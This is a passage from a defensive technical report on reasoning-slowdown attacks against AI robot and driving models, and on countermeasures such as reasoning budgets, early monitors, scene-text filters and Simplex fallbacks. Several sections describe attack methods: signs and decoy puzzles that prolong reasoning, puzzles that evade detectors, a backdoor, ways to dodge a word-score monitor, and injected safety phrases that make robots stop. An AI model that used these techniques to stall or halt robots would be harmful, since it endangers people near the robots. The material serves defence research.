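Teymoorianfard and colleagues found that latency grew linearly with the number of reasoning tokens, but they do not say how many seconds the successful attacks added. Doubling a short trace adds little time. At the speeds Li and colleagues measured, it would add about 0.27 seconds to an Alpamayo 1.5 decision, for a total of 0.99 seconds. The car on an open street would still have more than 2 seconds to spare. Some traces may have been much more than twice as long, but the success rate does not show how many.

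The open-loop test also measured safety in the scenes where the slowdown attack succeeded. The table shows how the lowest time to collision changed, meaning the time left before the car would hit another road user.

| Model | Collision rate under attack | Change in collision rate | Change in lowest time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 | 6.7% | −2.4 points | −125 ms |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 10.1% | +5.1 points | −72 ms |

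The collision rate fell for one model and rose for the other. The attack succeeded on about 48 scenes with Alpamayo 1 and 20 with Alpamayo 1.5, so each change amounts to roughly one scene. The researchers checked the planned path against the recorded positions of other road users. A higher collision rate therefore means that the damaged prompt led to a worse path, and doesn't measure the effect of deciding late.

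The closed-loop test used 50 simulated drives. For each decision, the model received one randomly damaged prompt, with no search for an effective one. A drive counted as slowed if its traces were more than 25 percent longer than normal for at least four decisions in a row. This happened in 8 percent of drives with Alpamayo 1 and 20 percent with Alpamayo 1.5.

The attack seldom produced many long traces in a row. The success rates were 44 and 38 percent when a single long trace counted as a success, but fell to zero and 10 percent when eight in a row were required. An isolated trace that is 25 percent longer would rarely make a car react late, so these results show that the attack works in a moving simulation, but not that it is dangerous there.

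Successful attacks on Alpamayo 1 led to three or four additional collisions in the simulator, depending on whether they targeted the path or the reasoning. Teymoorianfard and colleagues do not report separate crash figures for the slowdown attack or say that the simulated car had to wait for the longer reasoning traces, so the collisions are not evidence that delay caused a crash.

### The missing closed-loop test

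Researchers have tested individual steps of a reasoning slowdown, but apparently not the full sequence in which a trigger causes a long reasoning trace, a late action and then a crash. Signs, decoy puzzles and altered images make models write more, and timing measurements show that the added text delays the output by seconds. In closed-loop simulations, perception delays made cars crash, and delays of up to 250 milliseconds made robot arms miss moving objects. ReasonBreak reports that damaged prompts can lengthen a driving model's reasoning during a simulated drive. These results suggest, but do not show, that prolonged reasoning would cause an accident.

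The inference from a slower model to a failed robot is strong for some robots. If a robot has to wait for its reasoning trace and keeps moving in the meantime, a 30-second delay will make it miss a 3-second deadline, and we don't need a simulation to show that. The inference is weaker for a driving model with short, template-like traces, or for a robot whose controller can stop for obstacles without the model. Gu and colleagues likewise write that researchers have to demonstrate physical harm for a particular robot, deadline and fallback instead of assuming it.

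A tester can supply this evidence with four sets of simulated runs, because an attack may change a decision as well as delay it:

| | Decision arrives at the normal time | Decision arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean input** | normal behaviour | effect of the delay alone |
| **Attacked input** | effect of the changed decision alone | effect of the whole attack |

The delays should come from measurements on the robot's own computer. The simulated world also has to keep moving while the model computes. Some simulators pause until the model answers, which removes the delay from the test and makes even a very slow robot look safe.

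The results also show what needs fixing. If the robot crashes with clean inputs and late decisions, it needs a shorter limit on reasoning or a better response to missing decisions. If it crashes with attacked inputs even when the decisions arrive at the normal time, the attack makes it choose the wrong action, and a time limit will not prevent that.

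## Setting a reasoning budget

A reasoning budget protects a robot from slowdown attacks only if the developer calculates it from the robot's deadline. Default limits usually serve other purposes, such as leaving room for long answers, and can be hundreds of times higher than a moving robot's deadline allows.

### From a deadline to a token limit

Suppose a robot needs its action 2.5 seconds after the camera takes the image. Processing the input takes 0.4 seconds, and the stages after the model, such as computing the movement, take 0.3 seconds. The developer sets aside another 0.3 seconds as a margin for ordinary variation. That leaves 1.5 seconds for writing:

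**token budget = (deadline − input processing − later stages − margin) × slowest writing speed**

At a worst-case speed of 40 tokens per second, the model can write 60 tokens in 1.5 seconds. If the action needs 15 of them, 45 remain for reasoning.

The formula must use the slowest speed measured on the robot's own computer. An average speed of 60 tokens per second would give a budget of 90 tokens, but whenever the speed dropped to 40, those tokens would take 2.25 seconds and the action would arrive 0.45 seconds late.

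The developer sets the reserve for the action by counting the tokens in the longest command the robot may need. "Brake" takes one or two tokens. The sample reply in *Gemini Robotics ER*, Google's developer guide to its robot planning models, lists ten labelled points and would probably take more than 100. A compact command format leaves more of the budget for reasoning.

Some models can't meet such a budget even without an attack. Alpamayo 1.5 usually reasons for 16 tokens, which fits easily, but the model in Han and colleagues' example took 115 tokens to answer when the sign showed only a harmless paragraph. A robot using that model would need a faster computer or a later deadline, which it could get by driving more slowly, for instance.

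The calculation also assumes that the robot can abandon an unfinished decision when a new image matters more. If it has to finish the old decision first, both decisions have to fit into the same 2.5 seconds. Subtracting the margin leaves 1.1 seconds for each, including 0.4 seconds for writing tokens. The model can write 16 tokens in that time, enough for the action and one token of reasoning.

### Why the limit needs a clock

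A token limit doesn't guarantee that the robot meets its deadline, because the model's generation speed can vary. A processor slows down when it overheats, and other programs compete with the model for memory. On a shared server, other customers' requests can also slow generation. If the example robot's model slows to 20 tokens per second, its 60 tokens take 3 seconds and the action arrives after 3.7 seconds, even though the model stayed within its limit.

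The software should therefore check a clock after every token and end the reasoning while there is still time to write the action:

**end the reasoning when time left ≤ reserved tokens / current speed + later stages + margin**

At 40 tokens per second, the 15 reserved tokens take 0.375 seconds. The reasoning has to end 0.975 seconds before the deadline, which leaves time for 45 tokens of reasoning. At 20 tokens per second, it has to end 1.35 seconds before the deadline, after only 15 tokens, but the action still arrives on time.

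The token limit is still useful alongside the time limit because it is the same on every computer and stops one long answer from filling the memory.

A check between tokens cannot interrupt slow input processing or a stalled processor, so the robot needs another timer outside the model. Gu and colleagues point out that such a timer turns a late result into a missing or partial one. The next section covers how the robot should respond to that result.

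### Making the model stop and answer

The simplest token limit stops generation when the model's total output reaches it, without reserving any tokens for the answer. If the decision comes at the end of the text, the robot is left with unfinished reasoning and no action. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Thinking ate all the tokens and hit MAX_TOKENS*, a developer reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had used its whole output limit on reasoning. The reply recommended a lower limit on the reasoning alone, such as 1,024 tokens.

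Software that controls the generation loop can do better by forcing the model to answer. In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) did this by appending a final-answer heading and the opening of an answer box to the unfinished reasoning trace. The model then continued with an answer.

A robot developer could use the same method. When the model reaches the 45-token limit or runs out of time, the software adds an end-of-reasoning marker, followed by the first words of a command. The model processes this added text in parallel, so this step takes little time. The software then allows only tokens that continue a valid command, and stops when the command is complete. The command is the model's best guess at that point and may be wrong, especially if the model used its 45 tokens to reason about a sign.

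A developer could also have the model give the action first and the explanation afterwards. Cutting the output short would then remove only the explanation, but the written reasoning could no longer improve the action.

The problem is different for a model with a separate network for movements. The network in Alpamayo works from stored results, so in principle it can plan a path from an unfinished reasoning trace. NVIDIA's guide to running the model on an in-vehicle computer, *Alpamayo-R1-10B (Vision-Language-Action)*, does not describe what happens when reasoning is cut off, so a developer has to test whether the network still produces a path and whether that path is any good.

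### What different controls guarantee

Gu and colleagues rank the ways to limit reasoning by the strength of their guarantee:

| Control | Guarantee | Tested against slowdown attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced limit | a maximum for the stage it covers | yes, with existing attacks |
| Statistical stopping | a maximum error rate on inputs like those used for calibration | no |
| Training for shorter traces | none, though traces are shorter on average | no |
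| Instruction to be brief | none | yes, and models still wrote long answers |

An enforced limit applies whether or not the system recognises an attack. Gu and colleagues cite a server-side system called PD3F that schedules requests by their expected use of resources and ends excessively long answers early. Under attack, it increased the number of requests the server could handle by up to 500 percent. That figure is for shared server capacity, but ending long answers early would also limit the delay for a single robot.

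The limit still has to be tight enough, since the pop-up attack on screen agents worked even under a limit of 2,048 tokens.

### Statistical stopping

The method in *Conformal Thinking* ends the reasoning when more of it seems unlikely to help. At every paragraph break in the trace, the software computes a confidence score, in most cases from the probabilities of the tokens in a provisional answer. It stops if the score reaches an upper threshold, which suggests that the model has found the answer. It also stops if the score is below a lower threshold that rises as the trace grows:

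**lower threshold = l + (u − l) / (1 + e^(−c × (tokens so far − s × B)))**

B is the maximum number of tokens, l and u are the threshold's lowest and highest values, s is the fraction of the budget at which the threshold is halfway between l and u, and c sets how steeply the threshold rises. With B = 1,000, l = 0, u = 0.9, s = 0.5 and c = 0.01, the model needs a confidence of about 0.04 to continue after 200 tokens, 0.45 after 500 and 0.86 after 800.

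The developer chooses a tolerable error rate instead of choosing the thresholds directly. For the upper threshold, an error is a stop with a wrong answer. For the lower one, it is a stop on a problem that the model would have solved with more reasoning, and the error counts for more if the later answers would mostly have been right. The software tries many thresholds on a set of solved problems, adds a correction because the set is small, and keeps those that meet the target. From these it picks the one that wastes the fewest tokens. The guarantee is

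**probability(true error rate ≤ chosen error rate) ≥ 1 − δ**

where δ is a small chance of failure, also chosen in advance.

Wang and colleagues tested this on competition mathematics with 40 random splits of the data, each with 50 problems for calibration. The error rate on new problems stayed below the target with the correction, but individual runs often exceeded the target without it.

The lower threshold matters more for slowdown attacks. When at least half of the test problems were too hard for the model, a rule with only the upper threshold saved little, because many traces never reached the required confidence and ran to the maximum. The lower threshold stopped most of the hopeless traces early. Contradictory requests and moral dilemmas could also make traces run to the maximum, since the model may never settle on an answer.

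But the guarantee depends on new inputs resembling the calibration problems, and an attacker can choose inputs that don't. Wang and colleagues found that the lower threshold controlled errors less well when the test traces were longer than the calibration traces, which is the change a slowdown attack causes. The upper threshold was hardly affected. Their tests covered mathematics and science questions, some with images, but not robots or attacks.

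Checking the model's confidence also takes time. *When Does Learning to Stop Help* (2026) therefore counts the tokens in every provisional answer, plus any reasoning the software has to resend to the model. It compares each stopping rule with a plain token limit that has passed the same statistical test. This comparison makes sense for a robot too, because if each provisional answer took 10 tokens, four checks would use 40 of the example robot's 45. Statistical stopping suits a planner that has many seconds and hundreds of tokens available, with an enforced limit as a backstop.

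### Training for shorter traces

Developers can also train a model to write shorter reasoning traces. CoT-Valve, a method that Gu and colleagues describe, uses a small add-on to the model to find a single direction in which shifting the model's parameters makes the traces longer or shorter. On school mathematics problems, the average trace shrank from 741 tokens to 225, and accuracy fell by less than 0.2 percent.

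At 40 tokens per second, 225 tokens still take 5.6 seconds. The reduction was measured on ordinary questions, and nobody has shown that the 714-token answer that a sign caused in the study by Han and colleagues would shrink in the same proportion. If it did, about 217 tokens would remain, nearly five times the example robot's reasoning budget.

Han and colleagues suggest LAPO as one way to keep a robot within its reasoning budget. LAPO trains a model to adapt the length of its reasoning to the task, but they did not test it against their signs. Gu and colleagues treat learned length control as a way to reduce how much a model usually reasons, not as a hard limit, because training does not guarantee a maximum length.

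Newer robot models are designed so that movement doesn't have to wait for a long reasoning text. *Fast-ThinkAct* (2026) reports that earlier reasoning models for robots write about 250 tokens per trace. Its model replaces these with a few learned vectors, six in one example, plus some more for positions in space. If a model generates 40 tokens or vectors per second, 250 tokens take 6.25 seconds and six vectors take 0.15 seconds. *VisualThink-VLA* replaces the text with selected image features.

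If the software fixes the number of these vectors, the attacker has no text to lengthen, and that stage has a maximum length. CoT-Valve shortens traces but doesn't set such a maximum, because the model's output still determines when the trace ends. A developer who chooses a model for its speed should therefore check whether the speed comes from a fixed number of steps or from a tendency to produce short traces.

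### Instructions to be brief

The easiest way to limit reasoning is to add an instruction to the prompt. Concise CoT, one method covered by Gu and colleagues, tells the model to reason concisely. It made responses about 48 percent shorter with a negligible loss of accuracy on tasks other than mathematics. Another method, TALE, estimates how hard a question is and then puts a matching token budget into the prompt.

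The model may not follow either instruction. The signs that Han and colleagues tested produced long answers even though the prompt asked for one sentence, and the BadReasoner backdoor also worked despite an instruction to be concise.

Asking the model to be brief is still worthwhile because it leaves more spare time on ordinary decisions, but an assessor shouldn't count on it when calculating the longest delay.

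### What a tight budget costs

A reasoning budget must be small enough for the robot to meet its deadline and large enough for it to do the task. If the task needs more tokens than the deadline allows, no budget will satisfy both requirements.

*CoTinyVLA* (2026) reports some of the few results for a robot model at several reasoning limits. The model has fewer than a billion parameters and writes out its reasoning before each batch of movements.

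| Token limit | Batches with reasoning cut off | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 28% | 90% |
| 64 | 6% | 95% |
| 96 or 120 | none | no difference between the two limits |

A limit did not lower the success rate until it began to cut traces off. The rate then fell only modestly, probably because a separate part of the model computes the movement and can work from an incomplete trace. A robot that has to read its command from the end of the text would do much worse. The success rates vary in steps of five percentage points, which suggests about 20 attempts per setting, so the difference between 90 and 95 percent may be a single attempt.

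In the same study, storing the model's plan for the whole task and reusing it was a better way to save time than cutting text off. The model had been writing the plan out again at every decision. Reusing it reduced the average output from 70 tokens to 26 and the typical latency from 2.65 seconds to 1.37, with success unchanged at 100 percent. These numbers imply a generation speed of roughly 35 tokens per second, close to that of the example robot. At that speed, raising the limit from 48 tokens to 96 would allow another 1.4 seconds of delay.

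In NVIDIA's driving tests of the first Alpamayo model, reasoning improved planning by up to 12 percent on challenging scenes and cut close encounters in simulation by 35 percent, compared with a version that only predicted a path. This suggests that removing reasoning altogether makes planning worse on hard scenes. The available comparison for driving is only between reasoning and no reasoning, so we can't infer from it how much worse a 20-token trace would be than a 40-token one.

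Training a robot model to reason may help even if the robot doesn't wait for the reasoning before it acts. At the same latency, the robot models that Lu and colleagues trained to reason succeeded up to 17.1 percent more often than versions trained without reasoning, even though their movements did not depend on the current reasoning text. A developer whose robot must act very quickly might gain more from this kind of training than from shortening the reasoning to a few words.

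**Hard but legitimate scenes** suffer most of the harm from a reasoning budget. Gu and colleagues warn that a limit on reasoning disproportionately harms difficult, legitimate requests. This harm can be hard to see in average accuracy. Suppose 5 percent of scenes are hard, and the budget lowers accuracy on them from 90 to 60 percent. Overall accuracy falls by only 1.5 percentage points, although the robot now fails on four times as many hard scenes.

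A developer should therefore test routine, hard and attacked scenes separately, at several limits above and below the planned one. For each group, the developer should report the share of correct actions, the share of traces cut off and the share of decisions without a usable action. If 45 tokens are too few for the hard scenes, the developer can slow the robot down, speed up the computer or keep the robot away from such scenes, because raising the limit would only replace wrong actions with late ones.

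It may also be better to withhold a poor answer. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) describes a method that uses the probabilities of an answer's tokens to decide whether a model with a fixed token limit should submit it. The method controls how often the model submits a wrong answer, on average over inputs like those used for calibration. Withholding an answer is worthwhile only if the robot can take another action that is safer than a guess.

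### Budgets that adapt to the task

A fixed limit has to be high enough for hard scenes, so the model wastes time on easy ones if it uses the whole budget. Gu and colleagues prefer budgets that adapt to difficulty for this reason, although they note that an attacker could target such run-time choices. A budget can adapt to difficulty and still limit the delay an attacker can cause if it varies only below a maximum set by the deadline.

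An attacker can exploit an adaptive budget by making an easy scene look hard. Suppose nine decisions in ten take 20 tokens and the tenth takes 45, for an average of 22.5. A sign that presents a dilemma could push every decision to 45 if it appeared in every scene. A robot with its own computer would still meet its deadline. A fleet that shares a server might not, because the server's load would double. If the operator had sized the server for the average load, the writing speed would fall below 40 tokens per second. The server needs enough capacity for every robot to use its full budget at once.

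An attacker might also try to make the reasoning end too soon. With a rule like the one in *Conformal Thinking*, text that makes the model confident in a wrong answer could trigger the upper threshold, and text that keeps it unsure could trigger the lower one. The robot would then respond on time, but its decision might be poor. Nobody appears to have tested this attack on a robot, so a developer who uses such a rule should include it in the tests for wrong decisions.

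*PACE* (2026) bases the budget mainly on time instead of apparent difficulty. The model plans the next step while the robot carries out the current action, and that action's duration sets the number of reasoning tokens, with priority for critical decisions. At 40 tokens per second, a four-second walk would allow 160 tokens and a half-second grip would allow 20. A sign cannot raise this budget just by looking complicated, but it might do so by making the robot choose a longer action or by changing which decisions count as critical.

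This works for planning the next step, but the robot has much less than four seconds to notice a person who steps into its path during the walk, so that decision needs its own budget.

### What developers can set on current models

Google runs its Gemini Robotics-ER models on its own servers, so developers can use only the controls Google offers. Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* presented an adjustable thinking budget as direct control over the trade-off between latency and accuracy. According to Google's guide to these settings, version 1.6 accepted a budget from 0 to 24,576 reasoning tokens and set the budget automatically by default.

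Google has since shut down version 1.6. In its guide for the successor, ER 2, Google recommends the "medium" thinking level as a good balance between latency and performance. But the guide's sample code sets the level to "high", even for the simple task of pointing at objects, so a developer who copies it may get more reasoning than the robot has time for.

None of these settings is an enforced limit. Google warns that a model may exceed its thinking budget depending on the prompt. This is a risk because an attacker may be able to control part of what the model reads. Even the "minimal" level, where available, does not guarantee that reasoning is off. Google Cloud's *Thinking* calls the budget a soft limit and says text resembling reasoning can still appear in the answer when the budget is zero.

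Google lists a hard limit of 65,536 output tokens for both ER 2 and its streaming version, which is meant for fast responses. Even at 1,000 tokens per second, an answer of that length would take more than a minute.

A developer's forum post, *thinkingLevel* (2026), suggests that very long traces can occur at a low setting without an attack. The developer logged 391 requests to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model on which Google built ER 2. Most used 700 to 2,000 reasoning tokens, but 36 used more than 60,000. In one of these, the model used 63,853 reasoning tokens on a 42-token prompt and returned no answer.

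The post is unclear about whether the "low" setting was active from the start. A second developer reported the same problem with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at "low", where two of nine requests used about 62,900 reasoning tokens. At "medium", none of the same nine inputs used more than 1,339. These reports are anecdotes about text services, and ER 2 may behave differently, but they are a good reason to run many ordinary requests at the chosen setting and look at the longest traces.

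A developer can always limit how long the robot waits for a remote model. But if time runs out before the service sends an action, the robot gets none from the model, and the developer can force an answer from the unfinished reasoning trace only if they can alter it. A hosted model is therefore a poor choice for any decision the robot can't safely do without.

NVIDIA publishes the parameters of its Alpamayo models, so a developer can run the token generation loop and add a time limit or force the reasoning to end. The example in NVIDIA's guide for the in-vehicle computer sets a maximum of 128 tokens, eight times the usual length of an Alpamayo 1.5 trace. Generating that many would take 3.2 seconds at 40 tokens per second, so the example robot would need a lower limit. The guide's settings also reserve memory for 4,096 tokens, of which up to 3,424 can be input, so a full-length input would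 leave room for about 670 tokens of output.

NVIDIA's examples for Alpamayo 2 Super, a 34-billion-parameter model, allow 512 tokens for a high-level driving decision and 1,024 for answering questions or labelling recorded scenes. The path-planning example sets no limit, so the maximum depends on the software's defaults. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) describes the reasoning traces as variable in length and lists one tested processor, a data-centre graphics card.

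Those limits are reasonable for the model's main purpose, labeling data and training smaller models offline. A developer who uses it to train a smaller model for the vehicle has to calculate a new limit for the smaller model.

### Why separate limits do not protect the whole decision

A robot can miss its deadline even when every component stays within its own time limit. For example, if the camera software is allowed 0.8 seconds, the planner 1.5 and the controller 0.5, an action can take 2.8 seconds. That would miss a 2.5-second deadline, although each limit looks reasonable compared with it.

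Delays from repeated calls add up in the same way. A planner may request a lookup, read the result and plan again. With a limit of 60 tokens per call, four calls can spend 6 seconds generating output and another 1.6 seconds processing input. Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker can design inputs that stay within each limit but still overload the whole system.

A limit can also fail because it doesn't cover the stage that causes the delay. For example, a limit on output tokens doesn't reduce the time the model needs to read a very long document, so the developer has to limit the input as well.

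TrackShield, a defence against the SlowTrack attack on object tracking, shows that limits can greatly reduce delay but don't shorten steps that run before them. It restricts how many objects the tracker compares in each frame. Gu and colleagues report that, on a small onboard computer, these limits alone cut the tracking time under attack from 139.9 milliseconds to 12.6. With another tracker, which also compares what objects look like, the tracking stage under attack took 10.94 seconds despite the limits. Comparing appearances took 10.85 of those seconds, and this step ran before the limits applied.

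The developer can avoid such gaps by giving each image a single deadline and passing the remaining time from stage to stage. If input processing takes 0.9 seconds instead of 0.4, the example robot's planner has 1 second left for writing, so its budget shrinks to 40 tokens, including 25 for reasoning. Retries and lookups count against the same deadline instead of resetting it.

Gu and colleagues found no defence shown to contain an attack across different stages and through to the behaviour of the whole system. A developer therefore has to test the complete decision with the longest permitted input, the slowest writing speed and every stage at its limit, all at once, and check that the action still arrives within 2.5 seconds.

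## Detecting long reasoning early and falling back safely

A reasoning budget stops the model in time, but it may leave the robot with a rushed answer or none. A monitor that predicts from the first few words that a reasoning trace will be long could signal the robot not to rely on that answer. The robot then needs a fallback action that it can take safely without the model.

### What an early monitor can measure

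Han and colleagues suggest a small program that reads the model's output as it appears and estimates whether the answer will be long. It could use the first words, the elapsed time or the probability that the model will stop soon. If a long answer seemed likely, the robot would switch to a shorter way of deciding. They did not build this monitor, and nobody appears to have tested one on a robot.

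Their search for triggers shows how the first words could give a warning. It assigned each word a weight:

**weight = log((count in long answers + 1) / (count in short answers + 1))**

The counts for long and short answers cover only the first 32 tokens of each answer. The word "ethical" had a weight of 4.26, the value that 70 appearances in long answers and none in short ones would give. A monitor would add up the weights of the words written so far. When one of the finished triggers was in view, the weights of the model's opening words totaled 29.5.

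The score's correlation of 0.73 with latency on Gemma3 means that answers with higher-scoring openings usually took longer. The correlation alone isn't enough to choose an alarm threshold or to estimate how many attacks the monitor would miss and how often it would react to a harmless scene. Testing on the finished triggers would also overstate the monitor's performance, because the search kept texts whose openings scored highly, and the monitor would catch those most easily. An attacker who knew about the monitor could look for texts that make the model begin with an ordinary description of the road and digress later.

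The warning may also come too late to save much time. In the experiment, writing the 32 tokens it needs took 2.5 to 3 seconds, as long as the example robot in the previous section has for its whole decision. That robot writes faster, at 40 tokens per second, so it would get the warning 0.8 seconds after it starts writing. But its budget ends the reasoning at 45 tokens, only a third of a second later, so the warning would mainly be useful for marking the forced answer as unreliable. A planner with a budget of several hundred tokens would save more time.

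On some robots, the length of the reasoning is enough to flag a problem without a word score. Alpamayo 1.5 usually reasons for about 16 tokens, so a 30-token trace is unusual. Length is less informative for a general-purpose model that writes 115 tokens about a harmless scene. Elapsed time is worth monitoring on every robot because it also reveals a slow server or an overheated processor. Repetition is a weaker signal, since the repetition detector tested against ChronoPatch stopped fewer than a third of the attacked answers.

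False alarms limit how strongly the robot should react to each alarm. A robot that makes a decision every 1.5 seconds makes 2,400 an hour, so a monitor that wrongly flags 1 percent of them raises 24 false alarms an hour. This is tolerable if each alarm only slows the robot briefly, but if each one stops the robot and calls an operator, the staff will soon switch the monitor off.

### Detectors that miss coherent puzzles

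Liu and colleagues tested whether detectors could recognise the ReasoningBomb puzzles, using Qwen3-32B as the model under attack. One detector measured each prompt's perplexity, which is how surprising the text is to a language model. GPT-4o then judged whether the prompt seemed designed to cause excessive reasoning. Together, these two checks flagged 0.2 percent of the puzzles. When GPT-4o instead read the first 2,000 tokens of each output, it flagged 1.3 percent. All the checks combined flagged 1.6 percent, although the model wrote almost 20,000 tokens per puzzle on average.

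The same checks caught every prompt from two older attacks, AutoDoS and Engorgio, whose prompts are either thousands of tokens long or not meaningful text. The checks failed on puzzles that read like normal requests. Combined, they could barely tell these puzzles from ordinary competition problems, 1.1 percent of which they flagged. Even a perfect output check would not help the example robot, because the robot would need 50 seconds to write 2,000 tokens.

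Gu and colleagues prefer enforced limits to detection because a hard but harmless input can use as much computation as an attack. Twelve ways of preprocessing images failed against a version of their GateDrain attack adapted to the preprocessing, and the onboard model still sent at least 99.8 percent of images to the server. They found no defence shown to withstand an adaptive slowdown attack.

A monitor could instead check what the reasoning is about and flag, for example, a robot that starts solving a Sudoku while choosing a corridor. Kumar and colleagues propose using a small model or simple rules to detect such digressions, but they did not test this. They cite evidence that pressure in the prompt can make models write more cryptic traces, which would be harder to check. The developer also needs access to the trace, which many hosted services hide.

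### Filtering the text a model reads

Filters act before the model starts to reason, so a good one would save the whole delay. But in the tests by Kumar and colleagues on MuSR stories, every defence that shortened the traces left accuracy below its normal 60 percent:

| Defence | Decoy | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 544 | 60% |
| None | general | 3,710 | 100% |
| Safety filter (Llama Guard, Lakera or GA Guard) | general | unchanged | unchanged |
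| GPT-4o removes irrelevant text | general | 3,034 | 0% |
| GPT-4o removes irrelevant text | tailored | 454 | 30% |
| A model rewords the document | general | 250 | 50% |
| A model rewords the document | tailored | 820 | 40% |

The accuracy figures are rough. Accuracy rose from 60 to 100 percent when the researchers added a decoy. There is no obvious reason a decoy would help, so the sample was probably small. The paper also gives one figure as 40 percent in the text and 30 percent in the table. But the fall to zero is too large to dismiss as imprecision.

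Requesting less reasoning did not help either. With OpenAI's o1 at its low effort setting, a decoy lengthened the trace 14.3-fold, from 345 to 4,940 tokens, compared with 9.7-fold at medium effort. Kumar and colleagues suggest basing the amount of reasoning on the trusted part of the input, such as the user's question. On a robot, this would mean setting the budget from the developer's prompt and the current errand, so that nothing in the camera's view could raise it.

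Words in the camera's view are harder to filter than words in a document, because the robot needs some of them. A car has to read speed limits and notices of closed lanes, and a delivery robot has to read room numbers. A developer can handle scene text in three ways:

| Method | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all readable text from the image | the robot cannot read the signs it needs | patches and altered images without words |
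| Tell the model that scene text is information, not instruction | a few extra tokens in the prompt | any text the model reasons about anyway |
| Pass on only text that fits the task | time for a text reader, and rejection of unusual but real signs | short false signs that resemble real ones |

Removing all text is realistic only for robots that don't need to read. Telling the model how to treat text lets the robot keep reading, but this depends on the model following the instruction, and nobody has tested the approach against signs that prolong reasoning. Even a model that follows the instruction may generate many tokens explaining why a sign does not apply.

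Checking the text against the task looks more promising for slowdown signs. The four triggers in the sign study each had about 70 words, far more than a road sign has, so a limit on words per sign would have removed all of them. An attacker would then have to find a much shorter trigger or spread the text over several signs. Gu and colleagues describe a related check that compares a traffic sign with older street-level photographs of the same place and takes a majority vote. In their evaluation, it stopped every attempt to change a sign's meaning, but nobody has measured its effect on delay. It could also reject a real sign that workers put up after the photographs were taken.

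### Choosing a fallback

No filter or monitor is reliable enough for the robot to do without a fallback. The right fallback depends on where the robot is and what it is doing when it doesn't get a decision in time.

| Fallback | Safe when | Unsafe when |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the last safe plan | the plan is recent and other sensors still check the path | the plan has run out or someone may step into the path |
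| Switch to a smaller model | it has its own time limit and does not read the same text | the sign slows it too, or the scene is too hard for it |
| Use a rule-based controller | simple rules are enough, as in keeping to a corridor | the robot has to interpret something unusual |
| Slow down | other traffic can adapt | fast vehicles follow closely, or an arm must match a moving belt |
| Stop fully | the robot is stable and in a harmless place | it is on a level crossing, in the air or pouring hot liquid |
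| Ask a person | the robot can wait safely for the answer | the person would have to react within seconds |

Most robots will use several of these in order. Slowing down is often a good first step because it gives the model more time. A car with 60 metres of clear view has 3.2 seconds to decide at 13.9 m/s, but 6.8 seconds once it has slowed to 8 m/s. A full stop removes the danger of hitting something ahead but can create a danger of being hit from behind. Gu and colleagues point out that when a robot stops safely, the result is a loss of service instead of a possible collision.

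Falling back to a smaller model reduces accuracy. Gu and colleagues describe a defence called Bounded Escalation, which limits how many images a shared server accepts and leaves the rest to a small onboard model. During a flood of requests from many false identities, limiting the total number of images accepted cut the 99th-percentile delay for legitimate users from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the server turned away 52.1 percent of legitimate requests from clients without credentials, up from 2.8 percent, and the estimated accuracy for legitimate users fell from 89.7 to 85.5 percent. A robot that relies on its small model should therefore drive more cautiously.

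### A simple controller that can take over

A fallback is of little use if it fails together with the model. The Simplex design avoids this by pairing a complex controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. According to Crenshaw (2008), Lui Sha described the design in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. The complex controller normally drives the robot, but a monitor tracks the robot's state and switches to the simple controller when the robot comes close to danger.

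The simple controller doesn't have to do the same job as the main one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which applies Simplex to controllers built on large models, treats this difference as fundamental. For example, a delivery robot's simple controller doesn't need to be able to find the right room, as long as it can follow a wall and stop before it hits anything.

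The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while the robot is still in that controller's region of attraction, the set of states from which it can bring the system back to a stable state. For a robot approaching a stationary obstacle in a straight line, the stopping-distance formula used earlier for the car gives the latest switching point, with the time to notice and switch replacing the model's decision time.

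A robot moving at 0.5 m/s that brakes at 1 m/s² and needs 0.2 seconds to detect an obstacle and switch to its simple controller must start this process at least 0.23 metres from a stationary obstacle. If a person is walking towards it at 1.2 m/s, it must start at about 1.1 metres, because the person keeps moving while the robot reacts and brakes. These distances do not depend on how long the model reasons, provided that the monitor and the simple controller have their own sensors and computing time.

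Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, show how to provide that independence on one computer. A hypervisor, software that divides a computer into separate virtual machines, runs the neural networks in one of them. The sensors, motors, monitor and simple controller belong to the other, which has an operating system with predictable timing. Without this separation, a long answer caused by a slowdown attack might take memory or processor time from the controller that has to respond to it.

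They tested the design on an inverted pendulum and on a rover with a camera and a laser scanner. The rover's monitor enforces limits on speed and on the distance to obstacles. They report that the fallback helped prevent faults caused by the neural networks, and they list missed deadlines among the problems that switching can handle. They warn that a robot that alternates between two controllers can become unstable. A common remedy is hysteresis, which makes the condition for switching back stricter than the condition for taking over.

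A more recent version, described in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026), chooses among several simple controllers. While the robot is running, it calculates the region from which these controllers can recover, so that the complex controller can be used for longer. In tests with mobile robots following a path, the design kept the robots safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults. None of these tests used a slowdown attack, but a late command is easier to detect than a wrong one.

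A fallback for driving must also let the car finish its trip, since a car that always stops avoids collisions but never reaches its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore also checks whether a command leaves the trip feasible, given the remaining checkpoints, areas to avoid and remaining budget. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the design to perception, which matters because a simple controller that received obstacle information only from the delayed model would react just as late as the model.

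### When the fallback becomes the target

An attacker who cannot cause a crash may be satisfied with a robot that keeps stopping. Gu and colleagues give the example of a program that checks whether a result is trustworthy and declines to answer when unsure. An attacker can make it decline every time. Two attacks on robots cause a stop directly, without any delay.

Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, simulated a household robot that receives an image, a task and a transcript of nearby speech. They added short safety warnings to the transcript, such as an order to stop or a report of an overheating motor. The table shows how often the model stopped the robot, using six of the most effective phrases:

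| Model | One phrase | One phrase three times | Three different phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 74.2% | 80.0% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 64.6% | 59.4% | 95.6% |
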